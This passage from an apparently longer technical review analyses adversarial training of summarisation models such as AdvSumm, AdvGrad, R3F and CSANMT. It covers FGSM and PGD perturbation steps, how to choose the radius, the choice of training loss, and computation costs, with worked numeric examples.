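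The model can also lower the adversarial loss without becoming usefully robust. If the encoder doubled *h* and the decoder halved *w*, every prediction would stay the same, but a step of 0.1 would lower the score by 0.15 instead of 0.3. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports this behaviour in networks whose hidden values had no upper limit. Miyato and colleagues normalised their word embeddings to prevent it. The Transformer's encoder ends with a normalisation step that holds the rows of *H* to a standard size, but the step usually includes learned multipliers, so *H* could still grow. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether it did.

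### Whether FGSM finds the worst summary

A summariser does not meet the conditions needed to support the claim by Gupta and colleagues that *H′* "must lead to the worst generated summary" of all the points within the radius.

FGSM finds the worst point if the loss always rises or always falls with each entry, whatever the others are. That holds in the two-dimensional example, where the score is linear in *h*. It fails when entries interact. Suppose that changing two entries by *a* and *b* changes the loss by

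$$0.1a + 0.1b - 4ab.$$

The gradient at the starting point is (0.1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both entries. With ε = 0.1, the loss then changes by 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, so the attack slightly improves the prediction. Raising one entry and lowering the other would have increased the loss by 0.04. FGSM finds the worst point here only if ε is below 0.025. Attention creates such interactions because the keys determine how much weight each value gets.

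Training can make the linear estimate less reliable. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) warns that a model trained against one-step attacks may have a loss that is flat at the training points but curves sharply nearby, so the gradient is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Mądry and colleagues observed a related failure with large radii, where classifiers trained with FGSM resisted its perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. With small radii, FGSM found nearly the same perturbations as PGD and was a reasonable choice for training. AdvSumm's radius may be small enough for this to hold, but the paper does not compare its one-step attack with a stronger one.

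Even the perturbation that exactly maximizes the loss may not produce the worst summary, because the loss measures how probable the reference wording is. If a perturbation moves probability from "resigned" to "quit", the loss goes up even though the summary is just as good. A perturbation that changes a single digit in a death toll might barely affect the loss.

### The mismatch between Equation 1 and Algorithm 1

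Gupta and colleagues describe the perturbation twice, and the descriptions disagree. Their Equation 1 is the FGSM step given above. Their Algorithm 1 repeats the following lines, where *e′* is the encoder output and *Per* the perturbation:

```
Per = gradient of the loss with respect to e'
Per = Minimum(Per, epsilon)
e'  = e' + Per
```

The algorithm does not take the sign of the gradient, and taking the minimum with ε limits only positive entries. In the two-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, the gradient (−0.538, 0.269) becomes (−0.538, 0.1), because −0.538 is less than 0.1. The first entry of *h* then moves by more than five times the allowed radius, and the loss rises by 0.47 instead of 0.09.

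In a real summariser, the perturbation is more likely to be too small. If the gradient entries are around 0.0001 and ε is 0.01, taking the minimum leaves them unchanged, and the perturbation is about a hundred times smaller than in Equation 1. The preprint multiplies the gradient by a factor η, which could correct for this, but the version published in November 2025 drops the factor.

Nothing limits the total change over several steps either. Each pass through the loop adds a perturbation to an already perturbed *e′*, so ten steps could move an entry by 10ε even if every step stayed within ε. The loop also counts from 0 to *t*, which normally means two steps when *t* = 1, but the text describes a single step.

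The experiments probably used Equation 1 rather than Algorithm 1. Gupta and colleagues write that they tuned "the value of ϵ in equation 1", and their results changed sharply with ε, which would be hard to explain with Algorithm 1. Under Algorithm 1, negative entries are uncapped, so the fact that summary quality barely fell at ε = 0.001 would suggest that these entries were small. The positive entries would presumably have been small too, so raising the cap further should have made little difference.

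Correct PGD would limit the total perturbation after every step. With step size α and an L-infinity limit, the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_H L(\theta, H+\delta, y)),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big),$$

where "clip" replaces anything below −ε with −ε and anything above ε with ε. If α is 0.04 and ε is 0.1, an entry that keeps moving upwards goes to 0.04, then 0.08, and then to 0.1 instead of 0.12. Starting from zero with one step of α = ε gives Equation 1 again.

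Zhu and colleagues divide the gradient by its Frobenius norm, take a step of length α, and scale down the whole perturbation δ if its Frobenius norm exceeds a limit. Clipping individual entries would be wrong under this kind of limit. If δ were (−0.12, 0.09), its length would be 0.15, and a limit of 0.1 would scale both entries by two thirds, to (−0.08, 0.06), leaving the direction unchanged.

### Training on the perturbed loss alone

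AdvSumm uses the loss on the original *H* only to find δ. It then updates the weights using only the loss at *H′*, although the finished summariser will always receive an unperturbed *H*. Other methods also train on the ordinary loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives equal weight to the original and perturbed losses, and Wu and colleagues add their adversarial term to the ordinary loss in FRSUM.

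Including the original loss would add little computation to AdvSumm. The first decoder pass already produces *G*, the gradient needed to train the encoder on that loss. A program could average *G* with the gradient from the second pass and backpropagate the result through the encoder once. The only extra work would be computing the decoder's weight gradients in the first pass.

### Counting the passes

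Perturbing *H* saves computation because the encoder runs before the search for δ begins. With *K* search steps, training needs *K* extra decoder passes and no extra encoder passes. Perturbing word embeddings changes the encoder's input, so each search step has to run the entire model.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the usual multi-step search increases running time by an order of magnitude. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, used FreeLB with a small model. Because FreeLB requires repeated passes, the entry replaced it on a larger model with a consistency loss, which had scored the same on the small model.

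How much AdvSumm saves depends on the lengths of the source and the output. The following figures are a derivation from the number of multiplications, not measured timings. Let the source have *n* tokens, the output *m* tokens, and each vector *d* entries. With the Transformer's usual proportions, one encoder layer takes about

$$n\,(12d^2 + 2nd)$$

multiplications, and one decoder layer takes about

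$$m\,(14d^2 + 2md + 2nd) + 2nd^2.$$

The last term is the computation needed to turn all *n* rows of *H* into keys and values. The decoder must repeat this in every pass because *H* + δ is different each time.

For an article of 1,000 tokens, a one-sentence summary of 25 tokens, and *d* = 1,024, as in BART-large, an encoder layer needs about 14.6 billion multiplications and a decoder layer about 2.5 billion, or 17% as many. The decoder layer needs this many, even though the summary is only 2.5% as long as the article, because computing the keys and values from the encoder output takes more than 80% of its multiplications.

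If the encoder and decoder have equally many layers, and every pass includes both a forward and a backward computation, the totals relative to ordinary training are:

| Method | Encoder passes | Decoder passes | Cost with *K* = 1 | Cost with *K* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perturbing *H* | 1 | *K* + 1 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| Perturbing word embeddings | *K* + 1 | *K* + 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

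One search step at the encoder output thus adds about 15% to the computation, while one at the word embeddings doubles it. This count excludes the final layer that assigns probabilities to the vocabulary, which would add a few per cent to the decoder's share. It also somewhat overstates the computation for both attacks, because the search for δ doesn't need gradients for the weights. FreeLB uses those gradients, so it needs only *K* full passes in total.

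The advantage is smaller in translation, where the source and output have similar lengths. With 30 tokens on each side, a decoder layer takes about a third more computation than an encoder layer, and one search step at *H* adds 57%.

Decoder-only models have no encoder to skip, but researchers also perturb their internal vectors to avoid searching over tokens, which *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) calls latent adversarial training. The gradient steps can still take a lot of compute. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps and perturbs the embeddings and three later layers, so every step runs the whole network.

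## How large a perturbation to allow

If the radius ε is close to zero, *H* + δ is almost identical to *H*, and the model trains as usual. If ε is very large, the perturbation destroys most of the information about the article, and the decoder learns to write reference summaries from noise. Gupta and colleagues call ε a "knob" that trades summary quality for lower bias, although each new value requires fine-tuning the model again.

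For small radii, ε is also the weight of a penalty. AdvSumm trains on the loss at *H* + δ, which is approximately

$$L(H) + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} |G_{ij}|,$$

so the training lowers the ordinary loss and the size of its gradient *G* together. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the same penalty for training that averages the ordinary and perturbed losses, where its weight is ε/2. A radius ten times as large thus penalises sensitivity to changes in *H* ten times as heavily, as long as the linear estimate holds.

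### The same number in different norms

Under an L-infinity limit, the largest first-order rise in loss is ε times the L1 norm of *G*, which is the sum of absolute gradients in the formula above. Under an L2 limit, all the entries share one budget. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\delta_{ij} \;\le\; \|G\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|G\|_2,$$

where the L2 norm of a matrix means its Frobenius norm. The two sides are equal when δ = ε*G*/‖*G*‖₂, so the best perturbation points exactly along the gradient instead of along its signs.

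In the earlier two-entry example, the gradient was (−0.538, 0.269), with an L1 norm of 0.807 and an L2 norm of 0.602. A radius of 0.1 lets the loss rise, to first order, by 0.081 under the L-infinity limit and 0.060 under the L2 limit. The gap is small because there are only two entries. In the earlier Flan-T5-base example, with 393,216 gradient entries of about 0.0001, an L-infinity radius of 0.01 raised the loss by 0.39. If the entries are all equally large, the L2 norm of *G* is about 0.063, so an L2 radius of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0006.

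To make radii comparable, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiply by a power of the number of entries *N*:

$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, N^{1/p}.$$

For the L2 norm, the factor is √*N*, the length of a perturbation that moves every entry by 1. Even after this conversion, the L2 attack is at least as strong, because its limit permits every perturbation that the L-infinity limit permits, and others. Suppose the decoder attends to only 10 of the 512 rows, and the gradients in those rows are all equally large. An L2 attack can put the whole perturbation in those rows and move each of their entries by about 0.07 instead of 0.01, which raises the loss seven times as much.

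The effect of a limit also depends on the length of the source text. If the decoder spreads its attention evenly over *n* rows, each row receives 1/*n* of the gradient that flows through the values. As the text gets longer, the L1 norm of *G* stays the same, while the L2 norm shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A fixed L2 limit on the whole matrix would therefore be about three times weaker for a 500-token text than for a 50-token one, a problem that an L-infinity limit avoids.

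Both limits affect some training examples more than others. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) points out that the rise in loss at a fixed radius depends on the size of each example's gradient. If the L1 norm of *G* is 10 for one article and 40 for another, ε = 0.01 raises their losses by about 0.1 and 0.4.

### Converting published radii

AdvSumm uses ε = 0.01, which limits each entry of the perturbation separately. Each row of Flan-T5-base's encoder output has 768 entries, so the perturbation to a row can have an L2 norm of up to 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28. For the whole 512-row matrix, the limit is about 6.3. For a 200-token article, the matrix limit would be about 3.9, but the limit for each row would not change.

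Wu and colleagues limit the Frobenius norm of the whole sequence's perturbation to 0.2 in AdvSeq, the training method that includes AdvSwap and also perturbs word embeddings. The search starts from random noise and takes one step of length 0.4 along the gradient. If the noise is within the limit, the result has a length of at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so its length after projection is always exactly 0.2. The step size therefore only determines how much of the initial noise remains. For example, if the noise has length 0.1 and is perpendicular to the gradient, the final perturbation is 0.194 along the gradient and 0.049 along the noise.

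Lee and colleagues perturb the states of T5-small's decoder, which have 512 entries per token, to create examples for a contrastive method called CLAPS. Their perturbations have an L2 length of 3.0 for translation and 1.0 for summaries. For question generation, they use 1.0 for the wrong examples and 3.0 for the correct ones. Their formulas normalise the gradient over the whole output, and the table assumes they did this. If they instead normalised each token separately, the change per entry for a 25-token summary would be five times as large.

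| Method and example | Vectors perturbed | Average change per entry | L2 length per token | L2 length of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSumm, Flan-T5-base, 512 tokens | Encoder output | 0.01 | 0.28 | 6.3 |
| AdvSumm, BART-large, 1,024 tokens | Encoder output | 0.01 | 0.32 | 10.2 |
| AdvSeq, BART-large, 512 tokens | Word embeddings | 0.0003 | 0.009 | 0.2 |
| CLAPS, 25-token summary | Decoder states | 0.009 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
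| CLAPS, 30-token translation | Decoder states | 0.024 | 0.55 | 3.0 |

The per-entry and per-token figures for the L2 methods assume that the perturbation spreads evenly, which it rarely does. For example, AdvSeq could apply its entire perturbation of 0.2 to a single word.

Measured this way, AdvSumm's perturbation is more than 30 times as long as AdvSeq's. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), which also perturbs text models during fine-tuning, compared L1, L2 and L-infinity limits over a range of sizes. It got its best results with an L-infinity limit of 0.0001, a hundredth of AdvSumm's. But these numbers are a poor guide to which method distorts its representation most, because the vectors being perturbed also differ in size.

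### Comparing the radius with the vectors

A change of 0.01 is large for an entry that usually lies between −0.02 and 0.02, but negligible for one that ranges from −10 to 10. In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) found that, in several Transformers, token vectors are farther from the origin in deeper layers. A radius tuned on word embeddings therefore can't simply be reused for the encoder output, and a fair comparison of layers needs a separate radius for each.

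In *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023) add noise to encoder outputs to hide personal information in texts. They found that the entries of BART-base's encoder output roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, but with far more outliers. Flan-T5's encoder outputs may have a similar scale, since *JUICE* (2026), a system that generates images and text, divides them by 0.2 before adding noise.

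If the encoder outputs of the models in AdvSumm have a standard deviation of about 0.2, ε = 0.01 moves each entry by 5% of a standard deviation. Miyato and colleagues used a comparable perturbation on word embeddings rescaled to unit variance. They found that a total L2 length of 5.0 worked very well for film reviews. That length is about 2% of a standard deviation per entry, given 256 entries per word and an average of 239 words.

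A radius defined as a percentage of the encoder outputs' standard deviation would be easier to transfer between models than an absolute radius. The standard deviation is easy to measure. *Latent Diffusion for Language Generation* (2022), which builds a text generator on BART's encoder, estimates the variance from the first batch of training data and divides by its square root.

### What happened at four radii

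Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-base with four values of ε on Multi-Neus, a dataset that pairs left-wing, right-wing and centrist news articles about the same event with a neutral summary. They measured political framing with an arousal score, which adds up ratings of emotional words. The second column below assumes a standard deviation of 0.2.

| ε | Share of standard deviation | ROUGE-1 | Arousal |
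|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 14.52 | 0.45 |

At a perturbation size of 0.001, arousal fell by 16% from its starting value and ROUGE-1 by only 1%. At 0.01, the drops from the starting values were 74% and 8%. Raising the size from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered ROUGE-1 by another 26.55 points, to 14.52, and arousal by only 0.39. A ROUGE-1 score that low suggests that the summaries had little to do with the references. Text that leaves out most of the story can easily contain few emotional words, so the low arousal at 0.1 is not a sign of neutral reporting.

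Gupta and colleagues call a radius of 0.01 the "sweet spot" and use it in their other experiments. The right choice depends on how much quality a user is willing to lose. Raising the radius from 0 to 0.001 lowered arousal by 1.19 for each point of ROUGE-1 lost, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered arousal by 0.58 per point. Someone who cares most about accurate summaries might prefer a radius of 0.001.

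The sweep is also coarse. Each value is ten times the previous one, so a better compromise could lie at 0.003 or 0.02. It covers only one model and one dataset, with 307 test examples, and the same ε may have a different effect on BART-large or XSum. The scores for ε = 0.01 are identical to those in the main results, which come from the test split, so Gupta and colleagues seem to have chosen the radius using the test data. That would make the main results on Multi-Neus look slightly too good.

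### Escaping the radius by growing

A model can reduce the effect of a fixed-radius perturbation by enlarging *H* and shrinking the decoder's weights to match, as the earlier example of doubling *h* showed. Scaling a representation often has little effect on a model's predictions. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a test on GPT-2 in which multiplying a late layer's vectors by a constant left the share of correctly recovered tokens at 22.54% and changed only the margins between scores.

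Miyato and colleagues closed this route for word embeddings by replacing the embedding $v_k$ of each word with

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},$$

where the mean and variance weight each word by its frequency in the training data. If the model multiplies every embedding by ten, the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold and $\bar{v}_k$ stays the same. *DeBERTa* (2020) introduced a similar fix for a language-understanding model, normalising the word embeddings before perturbing them. Its stated reason is that the lengths of embeddings vary between words and between models, and more so in models with billions of parameters, which makes adversarial training unstable. Normalising improved the results substantially, although the team tested it only on its 1.5-billion-parameter model.

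BART and T5 carry out the encoder's final normalisation differently. In BART, each encoder layer ends with layer normalisation, which shifts and scales every token's vector to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. T5 normalises once more after its last encoder layer, using a simpler formula:

$$h_j \leftarrow \gamma_j\, \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}.$$

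Without the learned multipliers $\gamma_j$, every row of Flan-T5-base's encoder output would have a length of √768, or about 27.7, whatever the earlier layers did, but the multipliers can change this length. In BART-base, the standard deviation is 0.2, while normalisation alone would give 1. This implies that its multipliers are typically around 0.2, though training can raise them again.

The scale of encoder outputs does seem to drift in practice. When Igamberdiev and Habernal trained BART further while removing some of its encoder-output entries, the remaining values became more spread out unless the training clipped them to between −0.2 and 0.2. That stage of training did not include adversarial perturbations, and adding them would further favor larger vectors.

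Gupta and colleagues trained AdvSumm using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00005. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so doubling a multiplier of 0.2 would take about 4,000 steps in the same direction. With batches of eight, for instance, one pass through the 203,577 training articles of XSum takes about 25,000 steps, and one pass through the 2,453 examples of Multi-Neus takes only about 300. The model could therefore escape the attack by growing the vectors within one pass on XSum, but would need more than ten passes on Multi-Neus. Smaller growth could also weaken the attack without anyone noticing.

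One simple remedy is to normalise *H* without learned multipliers before adding δ, as *JUICE* does with its image representations before adding noise, but a pretrained decoder would then have to adapt to the new scale. Another is to recompute the standard deviation of *H* at each step and keep ε at a fixed percentage of it. In the earlier two-entry example, doubling *h* and halving *w* reduced the damage done by a step of 0.1 from 0.3 to 0.15. With a proportional radius, the step would grow to 0.2 and the damage would stay at 0.3.

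### Distance and meaning

Even a well-scaled radius limits only the length of a change, and its direction can affect the meaning more. In CLAPS, Lee and colleagues perturb the decoder's states for a reference summary in two ways and convert the results back to words. The reference is "An ancient board game has been found in a Chinese Tomb." A step of length 1.0 that lowers the reference's probability yields "America's gained vast Africa most well geographical countries, 22". The other perturbation takes two steps of length 1.0 each, the second of which keeps the model's predictions close to the originals, and only changes "found" to "discovered".

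BART can likewise tolerate some large changes to its encoder output. Igamberdiev and Habernal clipped every entry to between −0.1 and 0.1, and the model still performed well. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, the clipping alters about 62% of them, and the root-mean-square change over all entries is about 0.13. That is more than the radius of 0.1 that ruined AdvSumm's summaries. However, clipping preserves the sign of each entry, while an adversarial step moves each entry in the most damaging direction. The safe radius for an attack is therefore much smaller than the ordinary distortion a model can withstand.

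### Taking the radius from translation pairs

Another approach is to derive the radius from texts known to have the same meaning. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize to More*, did this for translation with a method called CSANMT. A separate four-layer encoder turns the source sentence into a single vector $r_x$ and its translation into another, $r_y$, by averaging over the tokens. Since the two sentences mean the same thing, the method treats the distance between them as an acceptable amount of variation:

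$$d = \|r_x - r_y\|_2.$$

The region of equivalent meaning consists of two balls of radius *d*, one around each vector. Each sentence pair thus gets its own radius.

Before training the translator, Wei and colleagues train the extra encoder to pull $r_x$ and $r_y$ together and push them away from negative examples. Each negative example lies on the line from the sentence's own vector to that of an unrelated sentence, somewhere beyond distance *d*. The encoder learns where the region ends from the negative examples closest to the sentence's vector. If *d* is 0.5 and the unrelated sentence is 2.0 away, a negative example can lie anywhere from just over a quarter of the way along the line to its far end.

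The method then draws 40 random vectors for each sentence pair:

$$\hat{r} = r + \omega \odot (r_y - r_x),$$

where *r* is either $r_x$ or $r_y$, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If $r_x$ = (1.0, 2.0) and $r_y$ = (1.3, 2.4), then *d* is 0.5. Starting from $r_x$ with ω = (0.5, −0.2) gives (1.15, 1.92), at a distance of 0.17. The values of ω come from a mixture of two normal distributions. One is centred on zero and varies most in the entries where $r_x$ and $r_y$ differ most. The other is centred on the average of the earlier draws, so that each sample depends on those before it. The decoder receives $\hat{r}$ at every position, combined with the output of its self-attention, and learns to produce the reference translation.

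A sample stays within *d* of its starting vector if every entry of ω lies between −1 and 1. The published algorithm does not enforce this. The second distribution has a standard deviation of 1, so about a third of its values fall outside that range even when its mean is zero. The average squared distance of its samples is at least *d*². Many of these samples probably lie outside the region.

CSANMT nevertheless improved BLEU scores on every task:

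| Translation | Model size | Transformer | CSANMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Base | 27.67 | 30.16 |
| English to German | Big | 28.79 | 30.94 |
| English to French | Base | 40.53 | 42.40 |
| English to French | Big | 42.36 | 43.68 |
| Chinese to English | Base | 43.86 | 48.06 |

On two smaller datasets, CSANMT gained 2.65 points for English to German and 2.8 for English to French. Its extra parameters explain little of this, since a deeper Transformer with as many parameters as the big CSANMT scored only 29.08 on English to German. Training took 44% longer because the model needed more steps to converge.

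The shape of the region seems to matter more than how it is sampled. On English to German, drawing ω from uniform distributions lowered the score from 30.16 to 29.78. Training the extra encoder only to make $r_x$ and $r_y$ similar, without the carefully placed negative examples, lowered it to 28.19. Averaging the ordinary encoder's outputs instead of using a separate encoder gave 28.71, only about a point better than the plain Transformer. This variant is the closest to perturbing *H*, so its small gain is a reason not to assume that distances between ordinary encoder outputs reflect meaning. The results don't isolate the effect of the random samples, though, because the finished translator also receives the sentence vector as input.

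The approach would be hard to transfer to AdvSumm. *H* has one row per token, and a sentence and its translation usually differ in length, so there is no row-by-row distance between them. A summary also leaves out most of the article, so the distance between the two would reflect missing content as well as differences in wording, and a radius based on it could permit changes to facts.

### Word swaps as a yardstick

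For summarisation, word swaps may offer a better guide. Chen and colleagues measured how far SummAttacker's swaps moved the states of BART's decoder. Across 20 cases, the average distance between the original and attacked states was 1.8 in the first layer and 2.5 in the last. If each state has 1,024 entries, as in BART-large, changing every entry by about 0.08 would produce a distance of 2.5.

We can't set the radius for *H* directly from these figures. Decoder states may have a different scale, and they depend on the words the decoder has already written, so an early difference can grow as the text continues. There are also only twenty cases, and some of SummAttacker's swaps change the facts.

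A more direct test would be to encode an article before and after replacing a word with a true synonym that has the same number of tokens, then measure how far each row of *H* moves. Repeating this over many articles would give a distribution of harmless shifts that could be used to choose ε. The shifts would probably be uneven, with the replaced word's row moving much farther than most others. AdvSumm's L-infinity limit is the same for every row, so a radius large enough to cover the replaced word's shift would let all the other rows move just as far.

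## The training loss and the number of attack steps

Once the search has found a perturbation within the radius, the loss determines what the model learns from it. AdvSumm trains on the cross-entropy at the perturbed encoder output alone:

$$L(\theta, H+\delta, y).$$

A second option keeps the ordinary loss and adds the perturbed one with a weight λ:

$$L(\theta, H, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, H+\delta, y).$$

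A third replaces the perturbed cross-entropy with a consistency loss,

$$L(\theta, H, y) + \lambda \sum_t \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t),$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the model's predictions at position *t* from *H* and from *H* + δ.

Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB is close to the second option. It averages the cross-entropy over *K* points along the search, the first of which is the original text plus a little random noise. Takase and Kiyono used the third option in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training* (2021). They found δ from the gradient of the cross-entropy and then penalised the divergence that δ caused.

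Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the reference word, while the KL divergence depends on the whole vocabulary. Suppose the reference word is "resigned", and two different perturbations lower its probability by the same amount:

| | Original | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| resigned | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| quit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| stayed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
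| KL from original | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Perturbation A moves probability to a synonym, and perturbation B moves it to an antonym. The cross-entropy is the same for both, but the divergence is 13 times as large for B.

A consistency loss penalises only disagreement between the predictions from *H* and *H* + δ. If a summariser wrongly calls a footballer Indian in both cases, the divergence is zero. The objective therefore still needs the ordinary cross-entropy to train the model to give the correct answer.

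Methods also differ in the direction in which they measure the divergence. Takase and Kiyono measured it from the original prediction to the perturbed one, while other methods add both directions, written KL<sub>S</sub> below. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which perturbs the instructions given to a model that reads images and text, measures it from the perturbed prediction to the original. It also holds the original prediction constant so that the model cannot lower the penalty by making its original predictions worse.

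### How AdvGrad works

AdvGrad is the part of AdvSeq, the training method of Wu and colleagues, that perturbs vectors instead of swapping words. It changes the word embeddings of the source *x* and those of the reference tokens *y* that the decoder receives. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw random noise $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$, with every entry between −0.01 and 0.01.
2. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy plus the symmetric divergence caused by the noise:

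$$L_o = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \text{KL}_S\big(p(\cdot \mid x+\delta_x,\, y_{<t}+\delta_y),\; p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

3. Compute the gradient *g* of $L_o$ with respect to each noise matrix.
4. Take one step of length α = 0.4 along the gradient and, if the result is longer than ε = 0.2, shorten it to that length:

$$\delta' = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_F}\right).$$

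5. Predict the reference again from the perturbed embeddings, and compute the symmetric divergence from the original predictions. This is the second loss, $L_i$.
6. Average the gradients of $L_o$ and $L_i$, and update the weights.

The random start is essential. The cross-entropy in $L_o$ uses the original embeddings, so the noise affects only the divergence. Without noise, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero.

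Because the search maximises divergence instead of cross-entropy, it can make the reference more likely. In the earlier two-entry example, the score was 1.0 with weights (2, −1), and the correct token had a probability of 0.731. Noise of (0.01, 0.004) raises the score slightly, so the search keeps raising it. A step of length 0.1 then increases the probability to about 0.776, whereas an attack on the cross-entropy would always lower it.

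The published algorithm also seems to start with too much noise. For a 512-token article in BART-large, noise with entries between −0.01 and 0.01 has a length of about 4.2, but the perturbation's length is limited to 0.2. After a gradient step of 0.4 and the projection, the perturbation would have a component of about 0.199 along the noise and only 0.019 along the gradient. FreeLB avoids this by dividing the noise by the square root of the number of entries. If AdvSeq's code does the same, the final perturbation lies almost entirely along the gradient.

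### What the consistency loss adds

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BART on XSum with each method. They measured faithfulness to the source with FactCC and with QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the source with those found in the summary.

| Training method | ROUGE-L | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.88 | 23.64 | 45.89 |
| FreeLB | 36.89 | 23.13 | 45.90 |
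| FreeAT | 37.16 | 23.23 | 45.16 |
| R3F | 37.24 | 26.10 | 45.83 |
| AdvGrad | 37.81 | 23.49 | 47.82 |
| AdvGrad, source perturbed only | 37.47 | 24.56 | 47.56 |
| AdvGrad, decoder input perturbed only | 37.70 | 23.85 | 47.75 |
| AdvGrad without KL | 36.89 | 23.13 | 45.90 |

FreeLB improved language-understanding models, raising BERT-base's GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4, but had almost no effect on summary quality. AdvGrad gained 0.93 points of ROUGE-L, but only with the KL term. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on adversarial examples with cross-entropy does not benefit BART. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because FreeAT, which also uses cross-entropy and updates the weights after every attack step, gained 0.28 points on XSum, though nothing on CNN/DailyMail.

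The ablation's scores are identical to FreeLB's on all five measures in the paper, so the two rows probably report the same run. FreeLB differs from AdvGrad in its search as well as its training loss, because its search follows the gradient of the cross-entropy. The experiment therefore shows that the KL-based method works better overall, but not whether its search or its training loss is responsible.

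The evidence that AdvGrad improves faithfulness is mixed. On XSum, it raised QuestEval by 1.93 points, a statistically significant gain over every baseline, but FactCC fell slightly. Wu and colleagues trust QuestEval more because earlier work found that it agrees better with human judgments. On CNN/DailyMail, AdvGrad raised ROUGE-L from 40.79 to 41.36 but lowered QuestEval from 51.15 to 50.67 and FactCC from 76.09 to 75.06. The paper's statement that AdvGrad improves QuestEval across datasets is therefore wrong.

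These results suggest that AdvSumm may be using the least effective of the three losses. Its ROUGE-1 scores were 2.1 to 3.7 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Restoring the ordinary loss and adding a consistency loss might recover some of that difference, but the results may not carry over, because AdvSumm perturbs a different layer with a much larger radius and aims to reduce bias. A consistency loss could even make AdvSumm less effective at reducing bias, because it pulls the perturbed prediction towards the model's original, biased prediction instead of towards the reference. Fine-tuning with each of the three losses at the same ε would show which works best for AdvSumm.

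AdvSeq takes about four times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 times the memory. The fourfold computation is expected, because the model makes predictions from the original text, the noisy embeddings, the AdvGrad embeddings and the text with swapped words, and backpropagates through all four. AdvGrad alone should therefore take about three times the computation. If the same procedure were applied at the encoder output, the encoder would run once and the decoder three times. By the earlier count for a 1,000-token article and a 25-token summary, that would take about 1.29 times the computation of ordinary training.

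### Random noise as a cheaper substitute

R3F leaves out the attack. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, designed it as a simpler version of SMART, a method that searches for the perturbation with the largest divergence. R3F draws noise *z* from a normal or uniform distribution and minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, \text{KL}_S\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x+z)\big).$$

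This is almost the same as AdvGrad's first loss, so comparing the two methods roughly measures what the gradient step adds. On XSum, R3F achieved 39% of AdvGrad's gain in ROUGE-L, but AdvGrad also perturbs the decoder's input. If the R3F baseline perturbs only the source, it is fairer to compare it with the version of AdvGrad that does the same, and random noise then accounts for 61% of the gain. On CNN/DailyMail, R3F achieved 37% of the full AdvGrad's gain. R3F did not improve QuestEval on either dataset, but it had the highest FactCC score of any method on XSum.

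Aghajanyan and colleagues tested their method, R3F, on BART. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.16 to 44.38 on CNN/DailyMail, from 39.29 to 40.45 on Gigaword, and from 24.19 to 30.31 on Reddit TIFU, a set of forum posts with short summaries. They count a backward pass as two forward passes and estimate that R3F takes 4 forward passes per training step, compared with 3 for ordinary training and at least 6 for SMART. The estimate for R3F seems too low, because the gradient has to run back through both the original and the noisy prediction, which would bring the total to about 6.

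It is perhaps surprising that random noise works at all, since it almost always misses the directions that matter most. For a small perturbation, the divergence grows with the square of its length:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta,$$

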